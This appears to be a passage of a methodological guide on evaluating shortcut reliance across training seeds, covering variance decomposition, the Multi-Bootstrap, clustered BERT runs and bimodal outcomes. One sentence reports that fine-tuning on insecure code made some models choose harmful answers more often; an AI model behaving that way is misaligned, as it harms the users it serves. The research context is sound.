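An evaluator can also save runs by adding them in stages and stopping once the answer is clear. The stopping rule has to be fixed before the first stage. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between identical methods about 14% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With tests after 10, 20 and 30 runs per method, each test would use a threshold of 1.7%. *AdaStop* (2023) describes a more elaborate procedure for reinforcement learning, which shuffles scores between methods after each batch and accounts for the repeated testing.

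If only three runs are possible, the claim can be narrower, such as "Three models fine-tuned this way had gaps of 61, 70 and 74 points." That result is useful, and readers can combine it with later runs, but it would not justify saying that the seed has little effect.

Three runs can also be enough to overturn a claim. In the Greek study, repeating one configuration with new seeds invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Even if the true SD were only 2.3 points, the bottom of its interval, two single runs would have to differ by about 6.3 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

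### Fixing the seeds in advance

All these calculations assume that the reported runs are an unselected sample. Suppose an evaluator trains ten models and reports the three with the smallest gaps. With an SD of 12.5 points, the mean of those three gaps will be, on average, about 13 points below the true mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that published papers sometimes reported only their best runs. It also split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and got a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between them. Comparisons of a few runs can therefore be unreliable even without selection, and selection can make them worse.

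An evaluator can also select runs less deliberately, by rerunning a model because its gap looks wrong or by adding seeds until the result looks convincing. Dropping failed runs is reasonable if the rule for failure was set before training and does not depend on the gap, but the report should still include the number of failed runs.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) shows how to make the choice of seeds checkable. Its plan assigned the same 30 seeds to both architectures. The experiment's log recorded the plan and its hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. Editing the text changes the hash, and the same experiment could not continue with a changed plan.

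For one experiment, Mao and colleagues used three seeds to choose the training settings, then ran the experiment with five different seeds. They kept every completed run, including one that ended at 21.5% accuracy while the other four in its group scored at least 98%.

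## Separating variation between runs from noise in the test items

A measured gap could change if the model were trained again or tested on a different sample of items. A large test set reduces the noise from sampling items but not the variation between runs.

If every retrained model answers the same test items, the SD across runs leaves out the noise from choosing those items, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out. In its example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, its number of correct answers would have an SD of about 5 across new sets of 100 questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that one model is better.

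Error bars in papers usually cover only the sampling of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports variation between training runs roughly twice as large as its error bar from question sampling. The paper compares retraining with an unchanged recipe to measuring one object twice to find out how precise the ruler is.

To study both sources, an evaluator needs a table with one row per run and one column per item, marking each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, because accuracies alone don't show which items changed together.

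### Instability across fifteen inference test sets

Zhou and colleagues trained eight natural language inference models with ten seeds each. Six were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another pretrained model), and two were versions of ESIM, an older network. The training data combined MNLI with SNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs. They tested every run on three ordinary test sets and twelve diagnostic ones.

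Larger test sets average out more noise from individual items, so the researchers adjusted each SD for size:

adjusted ratio = (SD on the set / SD on MNLI) × √(items in the set / items in MNLI)

The ratio would be close to 1 if the items in both sets varied independently and by similar amounts. The highest ratio was 27, for RoBERTa-large on a stress test of numerical reasoning, where its SD was 5.25 points compared with 0.17 on MNLI. BERT-base had a ratio of 11 on HANS. The paper's introduction calls the ratio one of variances, but the formula uses SDs.

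Some diagnostic sets were as stable as MNLI. On EQUATE, a test of reasoning about quantities, BERT-base's ratio was 1.0 for the part with real-world sentences and 13 for the part with synthetic ones.

Zhou and colleagues describe the instability as consistent across models, but ESIM is an exception on HANS, with a ratio of 0.8. Its mean accuracy there was 49.9%, close to the 50% that a model would score by always answering "entailment". ESIM was probably stable because every run failed in the same way.

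The effect was weaker in reading comprehension. The researchers trained BERT-base and XLNet-base on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a stretch of text from a passage. They tested both models on AddSent, which adds a distracting sentence to the passage. The SD of BERT's F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, rose from 0.13 to 0.57 points. After adjustment, the ratio was 2.6 for BERT and 1.8 for XLNet. On AddOneSent, a related set, the ratios were 1.6 and 1.0.

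The choice of checkpoint may contribute to the variation between seeds, but better selection does not remove it. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint that does best on ordinary items, but during training, accuracy on those items was a poor guide to accuracy on most diagnostic sets. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried choosing BERT's checkpoint on 80% of each diagnostic set and testing it on the other 20%. On HANS, this raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the SD fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On a stress test about word overlap, the SD tripled.

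### Splitting the variance by item

Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to items whose results change together across runs. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on N items is the average of these values, so the difference between a run's accuracy and the mean across runs is the average of the corresponding differences on each item.

Squaring that average multiplies each item's distance by itself and by every other item's distance. Averaged over runs, the product of an item's distance with itself is the item's variance, and the product for two different items is their covariance. This gives

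Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of different items once. The single-item part adds up N variances and divides by N², so it shrinks as the test set grows. The covariance part adds up about N²/2 pairs, so it need not shrink at all.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the model answers each one correctly in half of the runs. If the items are uncorrelated, accuracy has an SD of 1.6 points across runs. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1, the SD is 15.9 points, and adding more items with the same correlation can't reduce it below 15.8.

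The table shows the split for BERT-base. All figures are square roots of variances, in percentage points, so only their squares add up.

| Test set | Items | Total SD | Single-item part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, training genres | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| EQUATE, real-world | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
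| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

The single-item part makes up 56% of the variance on MNLI but less than 1% on HANS. HANS's total variance is about 230 times its single-item part, so the score on its 30,000 items varies between runs about as much as a score on 130 unrelated items would.

In the variance of a gap, the covariance between two items is added if both come from the same condition and subtracted if one is aligned and the other conflicting.

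### Why template items change together

HANS items from the same template differ only in their words, so a run that handles a subject-object swap correctly with doctors and lawyers will probably also do so with senators and artists. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between items during training, HANS showed clear blocks matching its templates, while MNLI's correlations were uniformly low.

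Similar wording cannot explain all of the covariance. The researchers print one of the most strongly linked pairs:

- "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" implies that the author encouraged the lawyer.
- "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not imply that the senators supported the manager.

These items come from different templates and have different labels. Their covariance is 0.278, the highest value possible with ten runs when dividing by nine, so five runs got both items right and the other five got both wrong. A general tendency to predict one label would have led runs to get one item right and the other wrong, so something else must link them. Because one item is aligned and the other conflicting, changes in this pair cancel out in the performance gap.

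Zhou and colleagues suggest that high covariance between items may mean a model is relying on a feature that many items share. For example, if runs differ in how strongly they follow word overlap, many conflicting items will switch between right and wrong together. Covariance between templates is better evidence of such a shared feature than covariance within a template, whose sentences are nearly identical. But a grammatical skill that only some runs learn, or a preference for one label, could produce the same pattern.

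Low covariance does not rule out a shortcut, because if every run follows the shortcut on every item, no answer changes between runs and all the covariances are zero. BERT came close to this on HANS's conflicting subsequence items.

Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance and building diagnostic sets with more varied wording and grammar. Varied wording keeps one odd template from dominating the result. But they also prefer test sets with low covariance, which is questionable when the aim is to measure a single shortcut. If runs differ in how much they rely on that shortcut, accuracy on good conflicting items should rise and fall together across runs.

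### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for the choice of runs and the choice of items at the same time. Like any bootstrap, it draws new samples from the observed data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. For the average accuracy of a set of models, the procedure is:

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the data, with replacement.
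2. Draw as many test items as there are in the data, also with replacement.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn items and average the scores.
4. Repeat these steps many times (the paper uses 1,000) and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

In the paper, the runs in step 1 are pretraining runs. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages over all of them whenever it draws that model.

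The paper describes three designs. The first compares a set of models with a fixed baseline, such as human accuracy. The second compares two methods that start from the same base models, so each draw uses the same base models and items for both. The third compares two methods that start from different base models, and each draw uses the same items for both but separate runs. In a test of whether one method scores higher, the p-value is the share of draws in which the difference has the opposite sign.

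The researchers used the last design to compare two sets of models. They had continued pretraining their existing models on text with swapped pronouns, and had pretrained new models on such text from the start. The new models had a lower average correlation with labour statistics, 0.19 compared with 0.26. The p-value for this difference was 0.132 when they resampled both runs and items, 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, and 0.053 when they resampled only the items. Someone who ignored the choice of items would have reported a clear improvement, although the evidence supported it only for the 60 occupations in the test.

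The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of both runs and items, because its mathematical guarantee applies as both become large. With five runs, its standard error for the runs' contribution is about 11% too small on average, because the bootstrap doesn't correct for the small sample.

### Adapting the Multi-Bootstrap to a gap

None of the paper's designs covers a gap, which compares two groups of items within each model. The following adaptation goes beyond what Sellam and colleagues propose or prove:

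1. Draw runs with replacement, keeping each run's aligned and conflicting answers together.
2. Draw aligned items from the aligned condition and conflicting items from the conflicting condition, so that each condition keeps its size. Use the same drawn items for every run.
3. If items share a template, draw whole templates within each condition instead of single items.
4. Calculate each drawn run's gap, then average the gaps.
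5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval for the mean gap.

Resampling each run's two conditions together preserves their covariance. Sellam and colleagues assume that a negative correlation is unlikely between two different models, but this may not hold for two conditions of one model. In the earlier invented example with five runs, resampling the conditions together gives a standard error of 7.1 points for the mean gap, while resampling them separately gives 5.8.

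Sampling whole templates has a partial precedent in the paper. The pronoun test has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, and the researchers resampled the occupations rather than the sentences for the bias measure.

An evaluator can repeat the procedure with the items held fixed, and again with the runs held fixed, to see which source matters more. The published results for the 100 BERT copies are enough for a rough version of this comparison. Their mean accuracy on conflicting lexical-overlap items was 28%, and the standard error of that mean depends on what could have been different:

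| What could have been different | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| The 100 runs | 1.2 |
| The 5,000 items, with the same templates | at most 0.6 |
| The five constructions | about 8 or more |

The last figure is large because the copies averaged 19% on subject-object swaps, 1% on passives and 45% on conjunctions. For the overall mean to be 28%, the other two constructions must average about 37%, so the SD between constructions is at least 18 points. Dividing this by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 8 points. This is only a rough guide because McCoy and colleagues chose the constructions deliberately rather than at random. Still, another hundred runs would make the estimate of the mean only slightly more precise, while five new constructions could change it noticeably.

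### Jordan's argument that the variation is harmless

Much of the variation between runs may be noise from the test items. The subtitle of Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) calls this variation "harmless and inevitable." Jordan argues that a seed that scores well is mostly lucky with the particular items in the test set and would do no better than average on others. The version published in 2024 has a more neutral title, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*.

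Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a network to recognise images from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had an SD of 0.15 points. Jordan split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, and the best run was no better than average. Errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did.

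Jordan uses this idea to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind:

estimated true variance = n/(n − 1) × [Var(accuracy) − (1/n²) Σ Var(Cᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test items. The bracket is the total variance minus the single-item part, so it equals the covariance part of Zhou and colleagues' split. As items are added, the single-item part shrinks toward zero, and only the tendency of items to change together remains. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for a finite test set having slightly too few pairs of different items, and it is close to 1 for large sets.

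| Training | SD on the test set (points) | Estimated true SD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet network | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| BERT-base, paraphrase task | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, paraphrase task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. By this estimate, real differences in quality between runs accounted for only about 7% of BERT-base's variance, compared with 86% of BERT-large's. Picking the best of many BERT-base runs would therefore gain almost nothing on new items, and the top 15% on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Jordan treats BERT-large's fine-tuning as an unstable exception.

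The other exception is distribution shift, where the test items come from a different distribution than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on several other image sets. The estimated true SD was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.07 on a new set meant to resemble them, and between 0.18 and 0.26 on three deliberately shifted sets. The true variance on the set of sketches was 58 times that on ordinary images. Jordan accepts that the variation is harmless only on the main distribution and leaves the cause of the exception open.

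Which runs scored higher also depended on the kind of shift. Two of the shifted sets contain many sketch-like images, and accuracy on one explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other. For every other pair of image sets, the figure was below 1%. A seed with a small gap for one shortcut may therefore not have a small gap for another.

### How far the argument applies to diagnostic sets

Jordan's estimator is essentially the covariance part, so we can use the figures from Zhou and colleagues to check Jordan's argument for BERT-base. On MNLI, the estimated true SD is 0.16 points, out of a total SD of 0.24, so more than half of the variance is test-set noise. On HANS, both SDs are 1.51 points, so almost none of it is. Ten runs give only rough estimates, but the difference between the two test sets is far too large for that to change the conclusion. Jordan's argument works fairly well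 for the ordinary test score but fails for HANS.

The claim that variation is inevitable does not explain the HANS results either. It rests on calibration, which means that if 35% of runs call certain images cats, about 35% of those images are cats. Jordan shows that for a two-label task with calibrated runs and little true variance, the variance on the test set should be about the error rate divided by twice the number of items. BERT-base's error rate on HANS was 37.7%, which gives a predicted SD of 0.25 points, about a sixth of the observed 1.51. Calibration fails on HANS because almost every run wrongly answers "entailment" on many items.

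One version of the objection still applies. Even an unlimited supply of HANS items of the same kind would come from the same templates, so the runs might differ only on those constructions and perform alike on others. An evaluator can check this by applying the estimator to constructions instead of items. On conflicting lexical-overlap items, the BERT copies had an SD of 12 points, and it would have been about 6 if the five constructions had varied independently. The estimated true variance is then 5/4 × (144 − 36) = 135, an SD of between 11 and 12 points. This estimate is rough because it uses only five constructions, but it suggests that the copies would differ about as much on other constructions of this kind.

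Test-set noise is a more serious concern for small diagnostic sets with varied items. On the real-world part of EQUATE, only about a fifth of BERT-base's variance between runs comes from covariance between items. To correct for this noise, an evaluator can subtract the single-item part of each condition's variance from the variance of the gaps. Suppose the gaps have an SD of 10 points, each condition has 100 items, and the average variance of an item is 0.15. Each condition then contributes 15 squared points of noise, and the corrected variance is 100 − 15 − 15 = 70, an SD of 8.4 points. With 100 items per condition, this noise could give the gap an SD of up to about 7 points even if every seed relied on the shortcut equally.

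## Checking whether the runs fall into separate groups

A mean and an SD describe a set of runs well if most gaps lie near the mean. But runs that learn different rules can form separate groups, and then very few gaps may lie near the mean.

Suppose 80% of runs have a gap near 70 points and the other 20% have a gap near 10, with an SD of 5 points within each group. The mean gap is 58 points and the SD over all runs is 24.5. Only about 6% of runs fall within 5 points of the mean, and about one in 700 falls between 25 and 55 points. Most of these models rely on the shortcut more than a model with a 58-point gap would, and a fifth of them barely use it. A reader who sees only the mean will probably imagine a typical model that relies on the shortcut fairly strongly.

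### The variance of a mixture

For two groups of runs, the overall variance is

Var(gap) = pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂² + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

Here p is the share of runs in the first group, μ₁ and μ₂ are the group means, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the SDs within the groups. The first two terms give the average variance within the groups, and the third comes from the distance between their means. In the example, the first two add up to 25 and the third is 0.8 × 0.2 × 60² = 576, for a total of 601. The distance between the means therefore accounts for 96% of the variance, and the overall SD of 24.5 is a very poor measure of how much runs in the same group differ.

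Very different sets of runs can have the same mean and SD. If half the runs had gaps near 82 points and half near 34, again with an SD of 5 within each group, the mean would still be 58 and the overall SD 24.5.

A change in the mean is also ambiguous. Suppose a new training method lowers the mean gap from 58 to 52 points. Every run's gap may have shrunk by 6 points, or the share of runs in the high group may have fallen from 80% to 70% while the gaps within each group stayed the same. In the second case, a single model trained with the new method will still most likely have a gap near 70.

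The t-interval for the mean also becomes unreliable. About a third of five-run experiments would include no run from the low group, and their intervals would be around 64 to 76 points, which excludes the true mean of 58. The nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true mean about a third of the time.

### Mixing the weights of two BERT runs

To find out whether the 100 copies of BERT form such groups, Juneja and colleagues compared the models' weights. They took two copies, A and B, and replaced each weight with a blend of the two:

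blended weight = α × (weight in A) + (1 − α) × (weight in B)

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moves the model in a straight line from B to A. At each step, the researchers measured the loss on a sample of 512 ordinary MNLI items. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates the two copies; otherwise, they lie in the same basin, a region of low loss.

The researchers first compared the five copies that scored highest on conflicting lexical-overlap items with the five that scored lowest. Blending two high scorers or two low scorers produced little or no barrier, but blending a high scorer with a low scorer usually produced one. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model all end up in one basin.

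To compare all 100 copies, they defined the convexity gap (unrelated to the gap in accuracy) as the height of the highest barrier on any part of the line. A barrier's height is the largest amount by which the loss on that part exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at its two ends. Suppose the losses at five points along the line are 0.40, 0.30, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.40. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier over the whole line is zero. But the loss rises by 0.08 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.08.

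A clustering algorithm then used the convexity gaps to divide the copies into groups of 88 and 12, without access to their HANS scores. The researchers repeated the procedure for models fine-tuned on QQP, the paraphrase task, using PAWS-QQP as the diagnostic set. PAWS-QQP contains questions whose words have been rearranged in ways that may change their meaning. The table gives mean scores with SDs in brackets. Scores are percent accuracy for MNLI and HANS, and F1 times 100 for the paraphrase sets.

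| Test set | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, conflicting lexical overlap | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| PAWS-QQP | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |

The mixture formula reproduces the SD in the original HANS results. The variance within the clusters is 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3², or about 108, and the distance between them adds 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5², or about 44. The total of 152 corresponds to an SD of 12.3 points, which agrees with the reported 12. Unlike in the invented example, only 29% of the variance comes from the distance between the clusters, and most comes from differences among the 88 runs in the larger cluster.

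A plot of the HANS scores alone might not have revealed these clusters. If each cluster were roughly bell-shaped, the smaller one would add only a slight bump at the low end, which is easy to miss with 100 runs. A researcher with five runs would have about an even chance of getting none from the smaller cluster.

On PAWS-QQP, the clusters differ by only 1.2 points. That is more than twice the SD within either cluster, so the separation is clear, but both clusters do badly and the difference hardly matters in practice. Ordinary QQP scores separated the clusters even better, and Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture what distinguishes them.

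More training would not necessarily move a run to the other cluster. The researchers followed the QQP models during fine-tuning and found that some runs near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. Runs near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre.

### What the clusters say about behaviour

Juneja and colleagues call the larger MNLI cluster "generalizing" and the smaller one "heuristic". These names overstate the difference, since the "generalizing" models averaged only 30% on conflicting lexical-overlap items, which is worse than guessing.

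Models that did well on conflicting constituent items tended to be in the smaller cluster, so the larger cluster relied more on a heuristic of its own, the constituent heuristic. The researchers conclude that the larger cluster is sensitive to sentence structure and the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. That distinction does not fully explain the scores, because a model that checked only whether the words recur would also fail the constituent items. It could still get some of them right by treating words such as "if" as a sign of non-entailment. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator should look for groups separately for each shortcut.

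Behaviour changes gradually from one cluster to the other. Within the larger cluster, runs closer to the boundary behaved a little more like those in the smaller one. A cluster label is therefore only a rough summary of a run and cannot replace its measured performance gap.

The smaller cluster may instead contain worse models overall, since its MNLI accuracy is half a point lower. The researchers think this is unlikely because models that do better on conflicting constituent items tend to do worse on MNLI, which suggests that the models use different strategies rather than differ in overall quality. But they measured MNLI accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation set, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

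The clusters may also be specific to BERT and this way of fine-tuning it. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI had barriers of similar size but did not form clear clusters. For BERT, training the new output layer first and then the whole model removed most of the clustering.

### Where in the network the runs differ

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues investigated which layers of BERT differ between the two kinds of run. They used stitching, which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers. If the two models represent sentences in similar ways, the combined model should still work.

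They took the ten copies with the highest scores on conflicting lexical-overlap items and the ten with the lowest, and stitched them together in pairs, joining the first layers of one copy to the remaining layers of another. They then tested each combination on ordinary MNLI items. Switching models in the early layers barely reduced accuracy for any pair. When the first model supplied more than about 75% of the layers (nine of BERT's twelve), pairs of a high scorer and a low scorer lost much of their accuracy, while pairs of two high scorers or two low scorers still lost almost none. A second measure, which compares two models' internal activations on the same inputs, also distinguished the groups only in the later layers.

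The runs therefore seem to process sentences similarly at first and diverge near the end. However, this experiment does not show that the runs form two groups. The researchers compared only the extremes and left out the 80 runs in between, and the extremes would differ even if the runs varied continuously. They did not try to sort all the runs into clusters.

### Tasks on which the results have two peaks

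In some tasks, the groups are visible from the scores alone. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* covers four tasks, with enough runs in each to show how the scores are distributed.

| Task | Runs per setting | The two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 250 | Failure or success on longer sequences than in training |
| Addition | 200 | Failure or success on longer sums than in training |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | 80 | Unusable answers, or valid answers at or above the level of guessing |
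| Turning statements into questions | 80 | A shortcut based on word order, or the grammatical rule |

The researchers trained small networks from scratch for three of the tasks. For MMLU, they randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into the two groups. When more than 20% of the mixture was MMLU questions, every run scored near or above chance.

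When results have two peaks, the most common result, or mode, can jump even though the chance of success changes gradually. Suppose failed runs score near 0% and successful ones near 90%. If the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55% as the model gets larger, the mode jumps from 0% to 90%, while the mean rises only from about 40% to 50%. The addition networks showed this pattern as they got wider or deeper. The mode rose sharply at one size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs rose more gradually. The change from two layers to three was an exception. Someone who trained only one model of each size could mistake a modest change in the chance of success for a sudden new ability.

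The mean can also mislead when the share of successful runs changes. In the counting task, mean accuracy fell over part of the range as the networks became wider, because wider networks were less likely to learn to count. Among the runs that did learn, mean accuracy rose with width over the whole range.

Accuracy can create two peaks by itself, because an answer changes from wrong to right when the model's probabilities cross a threshold. The researchers repeated the analysis using the loss instead of accuracy, since the loss has no such threshold, and the two peaks remained. The same check would be useful with HANS, where a small shift in probability could change the answers to hundreds of items from one template at once.

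### Runs that switch rules, and a third group

The question task, in which a model turns a statement into a question, is the closest to a study of shortcuts. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained models on it with 50 seeds per setting. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move the main clause's auxiliary verb and produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fit both rules, and every model scored 100% on ordinary test items, so each model's gap is 100 points minus its accuracy on items where the two rules give different answers.

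Runs whose accuracy on conflicting items had settled always scored 0% or 100% on those items, so the gap was either 100 points or zero. Other runs kept swinging between the rules during training and ended with accuracy somewhere in between. The two peaks were clear only after the researchers excluded these unstable runs. Excluding them is reasonable for studying the rules, but a claim about what the training procedure produces has to include every run.

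Which group an unstable run falls into depends on when training stops, so it helps to measure the gap at several points late in training. The checkpoint that fine-tuning starts from can matter too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on insecure computer code. Some models then chose harmful answers more often, while others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from one stage to another.

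There may also be more than two groups. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data, one based on counting opening and closing brackets and the other on checking whether they were properly nested. On new strings where these rules disagree, some models followed a third rule based only on the first bracket. The researchers found this group by comparing outputs string by string, which can separate groups even when their accuracies are similar. They had varied the number of layers and other settings as well as the seed, and the third group contained only one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The clusters therefore do not show how often changing the seed alone would change the rule.

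### How to check for groups

The first step is to plot the gap of every run as a separate point, because a mean and an SD from a few runs cannot show whether the runs fall into groups. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava report a mean of 9.5% and an SD of 9.8 points for three BERT runs on conflicting lexical-overlap items. These figures would fit scores of about 4%, 4% and 21%, which might suggest two groups, but they would also fit 0%, 9% and 20%, which would not.

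Before looking at the plot, the evaluator should fix a threshold for the gap. It can come from a practical requirement, such as the largest gap acceptable in use, or from pilot runs that are then left out of the count. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the plot will tend to put it in the widest empty space, which makes almost any set of runs look like two groups. Qin and colleagues counted runs with accuracy above 95% or below 5% as committed to a rule. With two cut-offs like these, the report should also give the share of runs in between.

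The next step is to report the share of runs above the threshold, with a confidence interval. The intervals in the table come from the exact binomial method, which also gave the earlier limits for experiments with no exceptions.

| Runs above the threshold | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 24 of 30 | 61% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

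If each group has enough runs, the group means are also useful because they show whether a new method changes the gaps within the groups or only the share of runs with a large gap.

Any continuous range of accuracies can be cut into tiers, so thresholds do not prove that the runs fall into separate groups. Yang and Park sorted their 278 pretraining runs into four tiers by accuracy after fine-tuning, with 3 runs in the top tier, 12 in the second, 47 in the third and 216 in the lowest. By this sorting, the 15 runs in the top two tiers generalized well (5.4% of the total, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%). But runs in the third tier could move to another when the fine-tuning seed changed.

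Hartigan's dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, without a threshold. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest single-peaked distribution. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* applied it to 80 runs on MMLU and found a p-value below 0.001 for the loss. With only a few runs, the test will miss most real groups.

Five runs are too few to infer two groups from a plot. If gaps are drawn uniformly between 20 and 80 points, with no groups, the widest empty space will cover at least half the distance between the lowest and highest gap in half of all sets of five runs. In the earlier invented example, with gaps of 28, 40, 56, 66 and 70 points, the widest space is only 16 of the 42 points between the lowest and highest gap, yet it is easy to see a low pair and a high trio.

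Estimates of a group's frequency are just as uncertain. In the Greek experiment, one of the three runs scored well below the other two. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes this as a failure in roughly one run in three. If the low score was a separate kind of failure, the 95% interval for its frequency is about 1% to 91%. With so few runs, a possible second group is mainly a reason to train more models.

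## Deciding which claims the results support

Once the evaluator has the performance gap for every run, they can decide which claims the results support about a single model, the training procedure, and how much the models rely on the shortcut.

### Four patterns and their verdicts

The verdicts in the table hold only if there are enough runs to trust the mean and SD, and if nothing except the shortcut explains the gaps.

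| Gaps across runs | One tested model | The training procedure | Size of the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mean, small SD | Relies on the shortcut | Consistently produces models that use the shortcut | The mean is a good estimate for most models |
| Large mean, large SD, every run positive | Relies on the shortcut, and its own gap shows how much | Tends to produce models that use the shortcut, but to very different degrees | Varies too much for a single figure, so give the range |
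| Mean near zero, large SD | May use the shortcut heavily, barely or in reverse, so its own gap decides | Has no consistent effect and does not prevent reliance | The mean describes hardly any model, so give the share of runs with a large gap |
| Small mean, small SD | Shows little sign of reliance, though it may be guessing | Rarely produces a large gap | Small, up to the limit that the interval allows |

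Whether a gap counts as large depends on its consequences, so the evaluator should choose a limit, for example 10 points, before seeing the results. The 100 copies of BERT had a large mean gap for both subsequence and lexical overlap. The subsequence gaps were nearly all close to 94 points, while the lexical-overlap gaps varied widely but never fell below 38. The large SD for lexical overlap does not refute reliance, because every copy was far above the limit, but it does make the mean a poor guess for any particular copy.

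The SD matters most when the mean is near zero. Suppose procedure A gives gaps of −45, −20, 5, 25 and 40 points, and procedure B gives −3, −1, 2, 3 and 4. Both average 1 point, but the SD is 34.2 for A and 2.9 for B. The 95% t-interval for the mean runs from −41 to 43 points for A and from −3 to 5 for B. The average gap under B is therefore probably below the 10-point limit, although five runs could easily miss an occasional large gap. A's results don't support the same conclusion, and anyone who deploys its fifth model gets a 40-point gap. A's negative gaps are also a warning, because a model that does better where the shortcut fails may have learned the opposite rule or may prefer the other label. Results like A's are a reason to check whether the runs form separate groups.

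A small SD does not prove reliance either. B's is small because all its gaps are close to zero, and even a large gap that barely varies can have another cause. Roughly speaking, a measured gap has three parts:

measured gap = effect of the shortcut + effect of preferring one label + difference in difficulty

All runs answer the same test items, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of items adds about the same number of points to every gap. This raises the mean gap but hardly changes the SD. If the conflicting items were 30 points harder for other reasons, every run would have a gap of about 30 points even if no model used the shortcut. More runs would make the wrong conclusion, that the models rely on the shortcut, look more certain.

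### Harder items and preferred labels

The way researchers sort items can put harder ones in the conflicting condition. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) sorted SNLI test pairs using a model that saw only the hypothesis. Pairs the model confidently got right went into the aligned condition, and those it confidently got wrong went into the conflicting condition. BERT, fine-tuned with five seeds, averaged 97.4% on aligned pairs and 62.6% on conflicting pairs, a gap of about 35 points.

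Human annotators also agreed much less often on the conflicting pairs, so some of the 35 points probably reflect ambiguous pairs or wrong labels. Sorting pairs by a model's mistakes tends to put mislabeled pairs in the conflicting group, because a wrong label will often disagree with what the hypothesis suggests. HANS seems less vulnerable to this problem, because crowdworkers did about equally well in both of its conditions.

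On HANS, a model that follows the overlap rule gives the same answers as one that always answers "entailment", because every item has complete word overlap. To tell them apart, an evaluator also needs low-overlap pairs with both labels. If a model wrongly answers "entailment" more often on high-overlap pairs than on low-overlap ones, overlap affects its answers, but if the rates are equal, it is just biased toward that label.

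### When the information is present but the answer is wrong

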